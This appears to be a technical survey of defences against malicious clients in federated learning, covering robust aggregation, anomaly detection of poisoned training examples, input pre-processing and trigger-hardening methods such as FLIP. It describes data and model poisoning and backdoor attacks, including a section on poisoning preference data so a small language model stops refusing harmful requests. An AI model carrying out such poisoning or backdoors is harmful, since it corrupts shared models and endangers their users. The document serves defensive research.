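# Anomaly detection and pre-processing as defences against malicious clients in federated learning

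## How malicious clients corrupt federated learning, and where a defence can act

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A server sends the current model to a set of clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the resulting change, and the server combines these changes into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and designed it with mobile phones in mind. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google now uses it in its Gboard keyboard, Apple in Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank in credit-risk prediction.

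Raw data and training both stay on the clients, so the server can inspect neither. A malicious client can therefore send harmful updates or train on corrupted data to ruin the shared model or plant hidden behaviour in it. The best-studied defence is robust aggregation, in which the server combines updates using a rule, such as a median, that a minority of extreme values cannot move far. Alongside such rules, anomaly detectors flag suspicious training examples, updates or clients, and pre-processing alters inputs or updates before the server combines them.

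### One training round

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a training round in five steps. The server picks n of the available clients, sends them the current model weights $w_t$, waits while each client computes an update, combines the updates, and applies the result to get $w_{t+1}$. A typical model trained on phones needs 500 to 10,000 rounds.

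What a client computes depends on the algorithm. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), client i runs the model over its $m_i$ training examples and returns the gradient $g_i = \nabla F_i(w_t)$, where $F_i$ is its average loss. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the server steps the opposite way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m}\, g_i$$

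Here η is the learning rate and m is the total number of examples the n clients hold. A client with more data gets more weight.

FedSGD needs an exchange with the server for every step, which is slow over a phone's connection. McMahan and colleagues therefore let each client take many steps alone. In FedAvg (federated averaging), client i starts from $w_t$, makes E passes over its data in batches of size B, and ends with its own model $w_i$. Its update is the difference $u_i = w_i - w_t$, and the server computes

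$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m}\, u_i$$

A client that has 600 examples, trains in batches of 10 and makes five passes over its data takes 300 steps before it reports back. Under either algorithm, the server receives a vector with one entry per model weight and no evidence of how the client produced it. For a small digit-recognition network that McMahan and colleagues tested, the vector has about 1.7 million entries.

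### Few large clients, or millions of small ones

In cross-silo training, the clients are organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, with fixed identities, and they usually take part in every round. Cross-device training draws on up to ten billion phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical round involves 50 to 5,000 devices, of which 5% or more drop out before finishing. A given device will probably take part only once during training.

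A server can judge clients by their past behaviour when they are ten hospitals, but not when they are phones, because it has no history for them. The threat also differs, because one malicious hospital among ten of equal size has a tenth of the weight in every round's aggregate, while one malicious phone has almost none.

Researchers commonly test defences with 20% of clients malicious. Khan and colleagues tested this on a language model, treating the roughly 300,000 users in a Stack Overflow dataset as clients, and the attack seriously damaged plain averaging. In that population, 20% is about 60,000 compromised devices. When fewer than 5% of clients were malicious, the attack did not harm plain averaging, even with no defence. An earlier study they cite found some damage at 0.01% on other datasets, so there is no universally safe level.

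### Honest clients disagree

Honest clients' updates can pull the model in different directions because their data differ, as when one person photographs cats and another photographs receipts. Such data is heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). To simulate it, researchers usually divide a standard dataset unevenly among clients. They draw a vector of class proportions for each client from a Dirichlet distribution, $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where p is the overall mix of classes, and fill the client's dataset to match. Every client gets the same mix when α is very large, and each client's data approaches a single class as α approaches 0.

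Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, among 100 clients in this way. With five clients per round and no attackers, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% as the data became more skewed, compared with 86% for training on the pooled data.

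There is no agreement on which α counts as severe. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses 0.5 to represent severe heterogeneity, while for Khan and colleagues 0.5 is the mild end of a range that goes down to 0.1. A robustness figure is hard to interpret without its α, because the same defence can perform very differently at the two values. Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean, a robust rule that drops extreme values before averaging, on a dataset of clothing images. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack, but from 80% to 59% when a fifth of the clients ran an attack fitted to that rule. Honest updates that lie far apart leave more room for a malicious one among them. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes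 the same pattern across the field.

### What attackers touch, and what they want

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples, for example by changing labels, and the client then follows the training procedure faithfully. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) distinguishes a static form, where the attacker corrupts the data once before training, from an adaptive form, where the attacker changes it every round in response to the current model. In model poisoning, the attacker falsifies the update itself and does not need to train at all. Poisoned data alters the update, so data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning. It is unknown whether data poisoning can reproduce every model-poisoning attack, but Avent and colleagues conjecture that it is strictly weaker.

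Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack tries to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor leaves the model working normally except on inputs with a chosen trigger or feature. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds, either when a small visual mark is present or, in a "semantic" backdoor, whenever the car is green. Khan and colleagues call such attacks much weaker because they affect only some inputs. But this also makes them hard to detect by monitoring overall accuracy, which hardly changes. Avent and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers who controlled 10% of the devices planted a backdoor even though the server was running anomaly detectors.

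A few attack families recur in nearly all the experiments. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, describes most of them.

| Attack family | What reaches the server |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Random vectors that reflect no data at all |
| Sign flipping | An ordinary update reversed in direction, sometimes enlarged |
| Small coordinated shifts ("A Little Is Enough") | Several updates inside the normal spread of honest ones, all leaning the same way |
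| Copying an honest client ("mimic") | Repeats of one genuine update, so that one client's data counts several times |
| Label flipping | A properly computed update that teaches wrong classes for some inputs |
| Fixed trigger (BadNets and its distributed version) | A mostly ordinary update that also ties a set pattern, or a fragment of it, to the attacker's chosen class |
| Optimised trigger | The same, with a pattern that the attacker has tuned to the model, so the update may depart less from honest ones |

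Noise and sign flipping are crude attacks, and Zhang and colleagues report that the standard robust rules are effective against them. Attacks that use small coordinated shifts came later, in response to those rules.

### Why one client can move a mean but hardly a median

Suppose five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 as their updates to a single weight. The mean and the median are both 1.0. If the fifth client is malicious and sends −100 instead, the mean falls to −19.24, but the median falls only to 0.9.

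Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that under any weighted average with non-zero weights, one client who knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector it chooses. ("Byzantine" describes a participant that may behave in any way.) The proof is a line of algebra that fixes the desired average and solves for the malicious client's update. In the example, a fifth value of −28.8 makes the mean exactly −5.

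Four robust rules are the standard replacements. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two that treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for that weight. The trimmed mean discards a fraction β of the values from each end, largest and smallest, and averages the rest. In the example, cutting one value from each end gives a trimmed mean of 0.9.

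The geometric median treats each update $x_i$ as a single point and finds the v that minimises the total distance to all of them:

$$\arg\min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v - x_i \rVert$$

Because the distances are not squared, a very remote point influences the result no more than a near one. Pillutla and colleagues explain that, with weighted clients, the result tolerates corruption of up to half the total weight.

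Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one of the updates it received. Each update gets a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ holds the n − f − 2 updates closest to $x_i$ and f is the number of clients that may be malicious. Krum returns the update with the lowest score. With f = 1 in the example, the scores of 0.9 and 1.0 tie at 0.02 and that of −100 exceeds 20,000. A variant, MultiKrum, averages the m lowest-scoring updates. Practitioners have long preferred it, but a proof that it is robust arrived only with Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

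### The honest majority, and how much it buys

If two of the five clients send −100, the median is 0.8, still a value that an honest client sent, but if three do, the median is −100. No refinement of the rule can fix this, because a server with no other information cannot determine which group of clients is honest. All four rules therefore assume f < n/2, and Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires a slightly stricter condition, 2f + 2 < n.

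If the two malicious clients in the same example send 0.7 instead of −100, the median is still 0.8. The moderate value does as much harm as the extreme one and looks far less unusual. Yin and colleagues warned that such values are hard to detect yet can considerably reduce the model's performance.

Theorists have worked out how close to the honest average a rule can be sure to stay. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) defines a rule F as robust with coefficient κ if, for every set S of n − f updates with mean $\bar{x}_S$,

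$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is κ times the spread of the updates in S. Since S could be the set of honest clients, the formula bounds the server's error by how much the honest clients' updates differ. Bareilles and colleagues show that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). For 100 clients, this minimum is 0.33 with 20 malicious, 2 with 40, and 24.5 with 49, so the guarantee weakens well before honest clients lose their majority.

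Heterogeneity also lowers the share of malicious clients that can be tolerated. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) allow the disagreement between honest gradients to grow with the size of their average, at a rate B. They prove that no algorithm can give a meaningful guarantee once the malicious share, f/n, reaches 1/(2 + B²). This limit is the usual one half when B = 0 and falls to one third when B = 1.

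Robust aggregation rules can do harm even when every client is honest. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of an odd number of honest clients, of whom just over half hold +1 and the rest −1. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum and both medians return +1. The paper also tests the rules on handwritten digits, with some classes much rarer than others and the data split unevenly among 20 honest clients. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%, because the models trained with the robust rules learnt the most common classes and ignored the others. In a second test, the classes were balanced but the data were still split unevenly, and 5 of 25 clients copied an honest one. Averaging reached 92.73% and Krum 37.33%. A server depends much less on its aggregation rule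 if it can identify malicious clients by other means or bring honest updates closer together before aggregation.

### Where a defence can act

A defence can act earliest on the training data. In ordinary machine learning, whoever runs the training can search the dataset for poisoned examples and delete them. Avent and colleagues point out that this does not carry over directly to federated learning, because the server has no access to the data. The check has to run on the client, where it can help an honest client whose data someone else has tainted, but a malicious client can skip it.

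Once an update arrives, the server can examine it alone, giving it an anomaly score or scaling it down if its norm is too large. The server can also examine all the updates together, looking for groups or outliers. Robust aggregation does this, and any defence against the copying attack must do so too, because each copy is a genuine update when examined alone. Finally, the server can test the aggregated model, or repair it by removing units that stay inactive on clean inputs. This repair needs a reference dataset that resembles the clients' data, which the server may not have.

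Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers and found recurring faults in how researchers test defences. They classify each defence by how it processes updates, what the server knows, and the stage at which it acts. A defence can process updates by filtering them (discarding them wholly or partly), re-weighing them, or modifying them. Five examples show how the three criteria interact.

| Defence | Processing of updates | What the server knows | Stage |
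|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Filters single values | All updates, no data | Before aggregation |
| FLDetector | Filters out clients whose updates depart from a prediction based on earlier rounds | All updates and recent history, no data | Before aggregation |
| FLTrust | Re-weighs each update by its similarity to one that the server computes itself | All updates and a small dataset | Before aggregation |
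| Cronus | Modifies: clients send predictions in place of weights | Only the predictions, no data | Local training |
| FedRecover | Modifies: estimates what clean updates would have been | All updates from every past round, no data | After training |

Most published defences resemble those in the first two rows, which filter updates on the server before aggregation. The scheme is built around the update, so it has no separate class for checks on training examples, which fit only loosely under local training. The column on the server's knowledge is the best place to start when choosing a defence. FLTrust needs a server with clean data, and FLDetector needs clients that return round after round. Secure aggregation rules out the ordinary form of every method here that inspects individual updates, because the server sees only their sum.

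## Flagging suspicious training examples

A detector gives each training example an anomaly score, and the defender deletes, relabels or down-weights the most anomalous ones. Researchers have used this approach, called data sanitisation, since at least 2008, mostly in centralised training, where one organisation holds the whole dataset. Federated versions run on the clients and reuse many of the same scoring methods.

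### Distance from the class centre

The simplest score is an example's distance from the average of its class. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two rules of this kind for problems with two classes. Under the sphere rule, an example x with label y gets the score

$$s(x,y) = \lVert x - \mu_y \rVert$$

where $\mu_y$ is the centre of class y. The defender discards every example above a threshold, chosen for instance so that 30% of the data goes. The slab rule counts only distance along the line that joins the two class centres, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart. Its score is $|\langle x-\mu_y,\ \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle|$, where $\mu_{-y}$ is the centre of the other class.

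Steinhardt and colleagues then searched for the most damaging attacks that such rules would let through. They first assumed a defender who knows the true class centres. On two image tasks (telling the digit 1 from 7, and dogs from fish), no attack they tried raised a linear classifier's error above 4%, even with poisoned examples amounting to 30% of the clean data. On film reviews, just 3% poisoned examples raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews have many more features, most of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker more freedom to craft harmful examples that stay within the thresholds.

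A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poisoned examples. With estimated centres, the defence still worked on both image tasks when the attacker added 5% or less poisoned data. At 30%, the error on the digits reached 40% because the poisoned examples had moved the centres.

### Spectral signatures

The sphere and slab rules target attacks that lower accuracy overall. A backdoor example can be an ordinary picture with one altered pixel and a wrong label, so distances between raw images do little to identify it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) instead uses the network's learned representation, the list of numbers that one of its last layers produces for an input. Training amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, and this shifts the representations of poisoned examples in a common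 direction.

The defender trains a network on all the data, poison included. Within each class, the defender subtracts the average representation $\bar{R}$ from every $R(x_i)$ and finds the direction v along which the results vary most (the top singular vector). The score is the squared distance along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v \big)^2$$

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples from every class, then retrains the model from scratch. The number removed from each class is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples expected.

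Suppose a class has ten examples and each representation has two numbers. Eight clean examples lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), two at each point, and two poisoned ones lie at (4, 3). The average is (0.8, 0.6), and the direction of greatest variation, v, is also (0.8, 0.6). Each poisoned example differs from the average by (3.2, 2.4), a distance of 4 along v, so its score is 4² = 16. The clean examples score between 0.04 and 3.24. A defender who expects two poisoned examples removes the three with the highest scores, which are the two poisoned examples and one of the clean examples at (−1, 0).

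Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In the worst of their main results, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. In most of the other tests, the filter missed ten or fewer. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to increase the natural variation, but it failed when applied to raw pixels.

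The guarantee behind the method weakens as poison becomes rarer. If poisoned examples make up a share ε of the class, and no direction has a variance above σ² in either group, the guarantee requires

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

When 10% of the examples are poisoned, the two averages must lie about 8 standard deviations apart, and at 1% about 24. Attackers may not need to poison more than 1%. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which adapts the method to models of program code, found that attacks at this level succeeded 100% of the time. Researchers have since applied the same projection to whole client updates.

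### Clusters and high losses

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also starts from a network trained on the suspect data. The method reduces the activations of the network's last hidden layer to a few dimensions, then splits each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. In one traffic-sign dataset, the attacker had relabelled stop signs bearing a sticker as speed limits, and these signs formed their own cluster. In the paper's experiments, clustering separated poisoned from legitimate data more than 99% of the time.

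K-means returns two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned, so the defender needs a second test. Chen and colleagues offer three. The one that takes the least computation compares cluster sizes, because clean classes tend to split roughly in half while poisoned examples form a small cluster. Another measures how well two clusters fit the data. The one that takes the most computation retrains the model without the suspect cluster, then uses the new model to classify that cluster. Legitimate examples mostly get their own label back, and poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from. All three tests depend on clean and poisoned examples forming separate clusters. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, leave the two groups poorly separated.

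An older approach flags examples with high training loss, because a model fitted mostly to correct data should make large errors on wrong labels. The Trim algorithm, which *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) describes as the state of the art for regression, fits a model to a subset of the data, measures its error on every example, and refits it on the examples with the smallest errors. It repeats this until the selected subset stops changing.

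### Moving the check to the client

Since the server cannot see the data, each client has to run the check alone, and it may have too few examples for the statistics to be reliable. For finite datasets, Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of examples that grows with the number of features and with 1/ε. When researchers split CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, the smallest client may hold little more than a hundred images across all ten classes.

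Some client-side methods keep the class-centre idea. In *Learning Cautiously in Federated Learning with Noisy and Heterogeneous Clients* (2023), each client averages the representations of its examples in a class and flags the examples least similar to that average. Most methods use the loss instead. In *FedCorr* (2022), every client first sends the server one number summarising how its local model behaves, and the server uses these numbers to separate clients with many wrong labels from clean ones. Each noisy client then uses the loss to pick out suspicious examples and replaces their labels with the shared model's predictions.

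To sort them, the client fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the losses as two overlapping bell curves. The curve with the lower average stands for clean examples and the other for mislabelled ones. An example with loss ℓ is clean with probability

$$P(\text{clean} \mid \ell) = \frac{\pi_1\, N(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1)}{\pi_1\, N(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1) + \pi_2\, N(\ell;\mu_2,\sigma_2)}$$

where N is the bell curve, μ and σ give its position and width, and π is the share of examples under it. A client with little data fits these curves badly. A client with no wrong labels still gets two curves, so the filter flags some of its good examples.

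*FedDiv* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) fits the mixture jointly. Each selected client fits the curves to its own losses and uploads their parameters with its model update. The server stores the latest parameters from every client, including those absent from the current round, and averages them, weighting each client by the size of its dataset. In the next round, clients use the averaged parameters as a shared filter and mark an example as noisy if its probability of being clean is below 0.5. If a client marks more than 10% of its examples as noisy, it drops their labels and relabels those on which the shared model is at least 75% confident. It then trains only on examples where the shared and local models agree.

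In FedDiv's hardest test on unevenly split CIFAR-10, about 60% of clients had wrong labels, and on those clients at least half the labels were random. FedDiv reached 85.3% accuracy, FedCorr 81.6% and plain averaging 67.8%. When each client used a separate filter, FedDiv's accuracy fell to 81.3%, slightly below FedCorr's, so its whole lead in this test depended on sharing the filter. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with natural label errors, FedDiv beat FedCorr by only 0.4 points.

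These tests involve honest clients with bad labels. The shared filter is a weighted average of what clients report, so a single malicious client could distort it and make honest clients discard good examples. *Learning Locally, Revising Globally* (2024) moves the sorting to the server, but the method still relies on clients to honestly report a loss or similar number for each example.

### When the model has already learnt the wrong label

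Loss is also unreliable after long training. *FedRG* (2026) points out that networks eventually memorise wrong labels, so the losses on those examples fall, while difficult but correct examples keep high losses and get thrown away.

*A Second Opinion for Every Label* (Peng, Zeng et al., 2026) avoids this by never scoring a label with a model that was trained on it. Each client divides its data into two parts. The clients jointly train one model on the first parts and another on the second parts, and each model scores the labels in the parts it was not trained on. Used directly, these scores reject too many correct labels. On CIFAR-10 they rejected 44%, because the models were unsure about difficult images.

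The client therefore adjusts each score for its own mix of classes and its typical labelling mistakes. Suppose there are 100 classes, 40% of labels are wrong, and the outside model gives the observed label a probability of 5%. If the client's mistakes are spread evenly over all the classes, the label has about an 89% chance of being correct, because a random error would rarely produce that label. If the client often gives this label to examples from the classes the model rates most likely, the chance is about 7%. The client keeps every example and weights it by this probability during training.

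This method, FedSO, reached 87.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 40% of the labels on each of 20 clients were wrong, compared with 83.7% for FedRG, 76.0% for FedCorr and 72.8% for plain averaging. FedCorr beat averaging by 14 points in Li and colleagues' test but by only 3 here, so results on one pattern of errors may not carry over to another. FedSO needs 40 to 120 extra communication rounds to train the two scoring models.

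Its scoring models work best when different clients make different mistakes, which then cancel out. When Peng and colleagues tested clients whose mistakes ran in the same direction, the scoring models agreed with 11.2% of the wrong labels, up from 4.7%, although final accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Colluding malicious clients would also share a direction, and could choose one that does more damage than ordinary mistakes.

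### Screening prompts before language-model alignment

A language model's training example may be correctly labelled but still have harmful content. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider clients who jointly train a small language model on private text without knowing that some of it is toxic. To align the model with human preferences, the clients use direct preference optimisation. Each example pairs a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and the model learns to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer to a dangerous request is a helpful one, the model learns to stop refusing such requests.

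A large safety classifier could catch such examples but does not fit on a phone. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained MobileBERT, a language model with 25 million parameters, to imitate Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion. The server trains this smaller model in advance on about 14,000 prompts, 40% of them malicious, and corrects Llama Guard 3's known misses. It then sends the smaller model to every client, which uses it to check each prompt before training. If the estimated probability that a prompt is unsafe exceeds a threshold, the client makes a standard refusal the preferred answer and the original harmful answer the rejected one.

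Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which already refused most directly harmful requests, on about 16,000 prompts, of which 40% were harmful. They tested no other poisoning rate. Training ran for 100 rounds with ten clients, two of which took part in each round.

| Measure | Original model | Trained on poisoned data | With FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, direct harmful requests | 10.8% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
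| Attack success, fixed jailbreak prompts | 83.6% | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Attack success, prompts refined by an automated attacker | 67.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| Full compliance with unsafe requests | 24.0% | 44.0% | 25.0% |
| Full compliance with safe requests | 92.8% | 97.2% | 94.4% |

FedDetox undid most of the damage on direct requests and did not make the model increase its refusals of safe ones. The fixed jailbreak prompts are a poor measure of the effect of poisoning, because they worked better on the original model than on the poisoned one. FedDetox was less successful on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The model scored 45.8% after training on clean data, 33.9% after poisoned training and 38.9% with FedDetox, so FedDetox recovered less than half of the loss.

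Zhu and colleagues also tried deleting the flagged examples, as ordinary sanitisation does. This lowered attack success on direct requests only slightly, from 30.8% with no defence to 25.6%. Most of FedDetox's benefit on this measure therefore seems to come from the refusals it adds rather than from removing harmful answers.

### A malicious client controls its own filter

FedDiv, FedSO and FedDetox protect honest clients whose data contain errors or examples that someone else has poisoned. A malicious client can switch its filter off, and the server cannot tell this from the update.

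*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) is designed to defend against malicious clients. Every client runs spectral signatures and activation clustering on its own data, then trains a small generative network to produce examples like the ones flagged. The server averages these networks and, after training has finished, uses their output to make the shared model unlearn the trigger. With up to 40% of clients malicious, the attack success rate fell to as little as 3.88%, with accuracy above 91%. But the method assumes that malicious clients only poison their data and otherwise follow the protocol. They must run the detector as instructed, without seeing what it flags, and train the generative network faithfully on their own poisoned examples. An attacker who controls the device's software has no reason to do so.

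Authentication narrows this gap only slightly, because an authenticated client can still skip its filter. It does establish which device or organisation sent an update, which stops outsiders from posing as clients, makes it harder for one attacker to enrol as thousands of clients, and lets the server exclude a client it has caught.

A stronger safeguard is attestation, in which a protected part of the client's processor signs a statement of which program it ran, and the server rejects any update without a valid signature. If the filter and the training both run inside that protected part, the client cannot skip the filter or falsify the training. This is practical for ten hospitals that can agree on equipment, but much harder for millions of phones of different makes and ages. The server's operator also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The client still chooses its data, so attestation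 rules out model poisoning but not data poisoning, which is the situation Wehbi and colleagues assume.

The filter then has to withstand data that an attacker has designed to evade it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found that a broad range of sanitisation methods are vulnerable to poisoning that adapts to them. A later study, *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), assumes the defender has a clean dataset on which to fit the sphere and slab rules, so the attacker knows the filter but cannot alter it. It proves that, under certain conditions, an attacker facing the slab rule cannot produce the model it wants. FedDetox's classifier has the same protection from tampering if attestation keeps it in place, because the server trains it on separate data. FedDiv's filter lacks this protection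 because it comes from the clients it is supposed to check.

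## Pre-processing inputs and hardening local training

A filter can misclassify examples. Other defences avoid having to identify malicious examples by changing every input or the way honest clients train. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences by when they act. During training, the defender controls the procedure and can stop the model from learning a backdoor. Once the model is in use, the defender controls only its inputs, so the backdoor stays in the model and the defender tries to keep triggered inputs from activating it.

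### Mixing training examples

Mixup is a common way of varying training data, which blends pairs of examples. *FedMix* (2021) gives the formula as

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

where x is an image, y its label written as class probabilities, and λ a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a poisoned picture has a white square in one corner and the label "bird". Mixing it equally with a clean picture of a cat gives a blend with a half-strength square and a label of half bird, half cat. This dilutes the trigger, but a fainter square still comes with a share of the "bird" label, so the model can still learn the link.

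CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture onto another and splits the label in proportion to area. If a piece of the cat picture covers a quarter of the poisoned picture and hides the square, the result has no trigger but is still labelled 75% "bird". If a piece containing the square lands on the cat picture instead, the full trigger appears with a label that may be mostly "cat", so the square no longer predicts the label reliably.

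*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping et al., 2021) compared mixup and CutMix on CIFAR-10 by adding a small patch to images of one class without changing their labels. With 10% of the class patched, the attack success rate was 45.6% without a defence, 23.9% with mixup and 7.0% with CutMix. It was 48.3% with spectral signatures and 44.0% with activation clustering. With the whole class patched, the rate was 98.3% without a defence, 99.8% with mixup and 14.1% with CutMix, which also raised clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary inputs) from 85.0% to 94.2%. The size of CutMix's effect is uncertain, because *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova et al., 2020) measured a rate of 36% in the same situation, averaging 4 runs rather than the 20 in *DP-InstaHide*.

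That earlier paper also tested poisoning that makes the model misclassify one chosen image. Mixing four images at a time reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 5%, but only to 55% when the attacker knew about the defence. Clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.5%. *Mitigating Backdoor Attack Via Prerequisite Transformation* (2023), a small single-author study, found that attack success remained high under both mixup and CutMix when the attacker changed the labels as well as the images. Most backdoor attacks in federated experiments change both.

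All this evidence comes from centralised training. The federated methods listed in *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) use mixing to handle heterogeneous data, not to defend against attackers. Like the filters in the previous section, mixing mainly protects honest clients whose data someone else has poisoned, because clean images contain no trigger to dilute.

### Testing and cleaning inputs at use

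A strong trigger overrides everything else in a picture, so the model's prediction hardly changes when the rest of the picture does. *STRIP* (2019) uses this to test each incoming picture. It overlays the picture with others drawn at random from a held-out set, runs the model on every blend and measures how much the predictions vary. In simplified form, the measure is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

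where $p_c$ is the share of blends that the model assigns to class c. With ten blends, an ordinary picture of a dog might come out as a dog four times, a cat three times, a frog twice and a ship once, which gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. A triggered picture might come out as a bird all ten times, which gives 0. The system flags inputs whose entropy is below a threshold.

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the test beyond images. The test doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it assumes that the trigger works on any input. It is also slow, because with ten blends each prediction requires running the model eleven times.

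Other methods try to remove the trigger. ZIP, which *MedFedPure* (2025) describes, blurs the input and rebuilds it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The original model then classifies the rebuilt image. *MedFedPure* adds detection and diffusion-based cleaning to a federated medical system, but it targets attacks on the inputs of a trained model. STRIP and ZIP were developed for centralised settings, but neither depends on how the model was trained. Whoever uses the model runs these checks, so malicious clients cannot switch them off.

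### FLIP: training against reconstructed triggers

Results from centralised training do not always carry over to federated training. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) tested a method that removes suspicious units from a backdoored model and concluded that removing units alone may not work well after federated training. It recommended adding a countermeasure during training.

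In *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), honest clients look for triggers in the shared model and train it to resist them. The method assumes that the trigger is a fixed patch and that honest clients have clean data. The server needs no data and combines updates as usual.

An honest client first searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put its pictures of one class into another class t. The patch consists of a mask m, which says how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern δ:

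$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\delta$$

The client adjusts both to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x'),\,t) + \rho\,\lVert m\rVert$$

where f is the model, ℒ is small when the model predicts t, ‖m‖ is the total size of the mask, and ρ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. A backdoor makes the search easy because the attacker has already taught the model to respond to a small patch.

Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, too many to search fully, so the client makes a quick search for each target class and then concentrates on the pairs it estimates it can harden most. If it has more than five images of each class in a pair, it searches in both directions. Otherwise it searches only from the class it has.

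Next, the client stamps the reconstructed patches onto clean pictures, keeps the true labels, and trains on these pictures together with the originals. This is adversarial training, or training on inputs built to fool the model. Finally, when the model is in use, the system rejects any prediction whose confidence is below 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the dataset.

The main tests used 100 clients with unevenly split data (α = 0.5). Four of the ten clients in every round were malicious, and they attacked continuously once the model had converged. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

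| Dataset | No defence | Hardening only | Threshold only | Full FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.7 / 100 | 97.2 / 22.4 | 96.9 / 51.8 | 96.6 / 1.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 80.4 / 100 | 78.8 / 30.7 | 79.7 / 98.5 | 73.0 / 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.8 / 84.7 | 75.3 / 52.5 | 72.9 / 83.1 | 71.3 / 22.9 |

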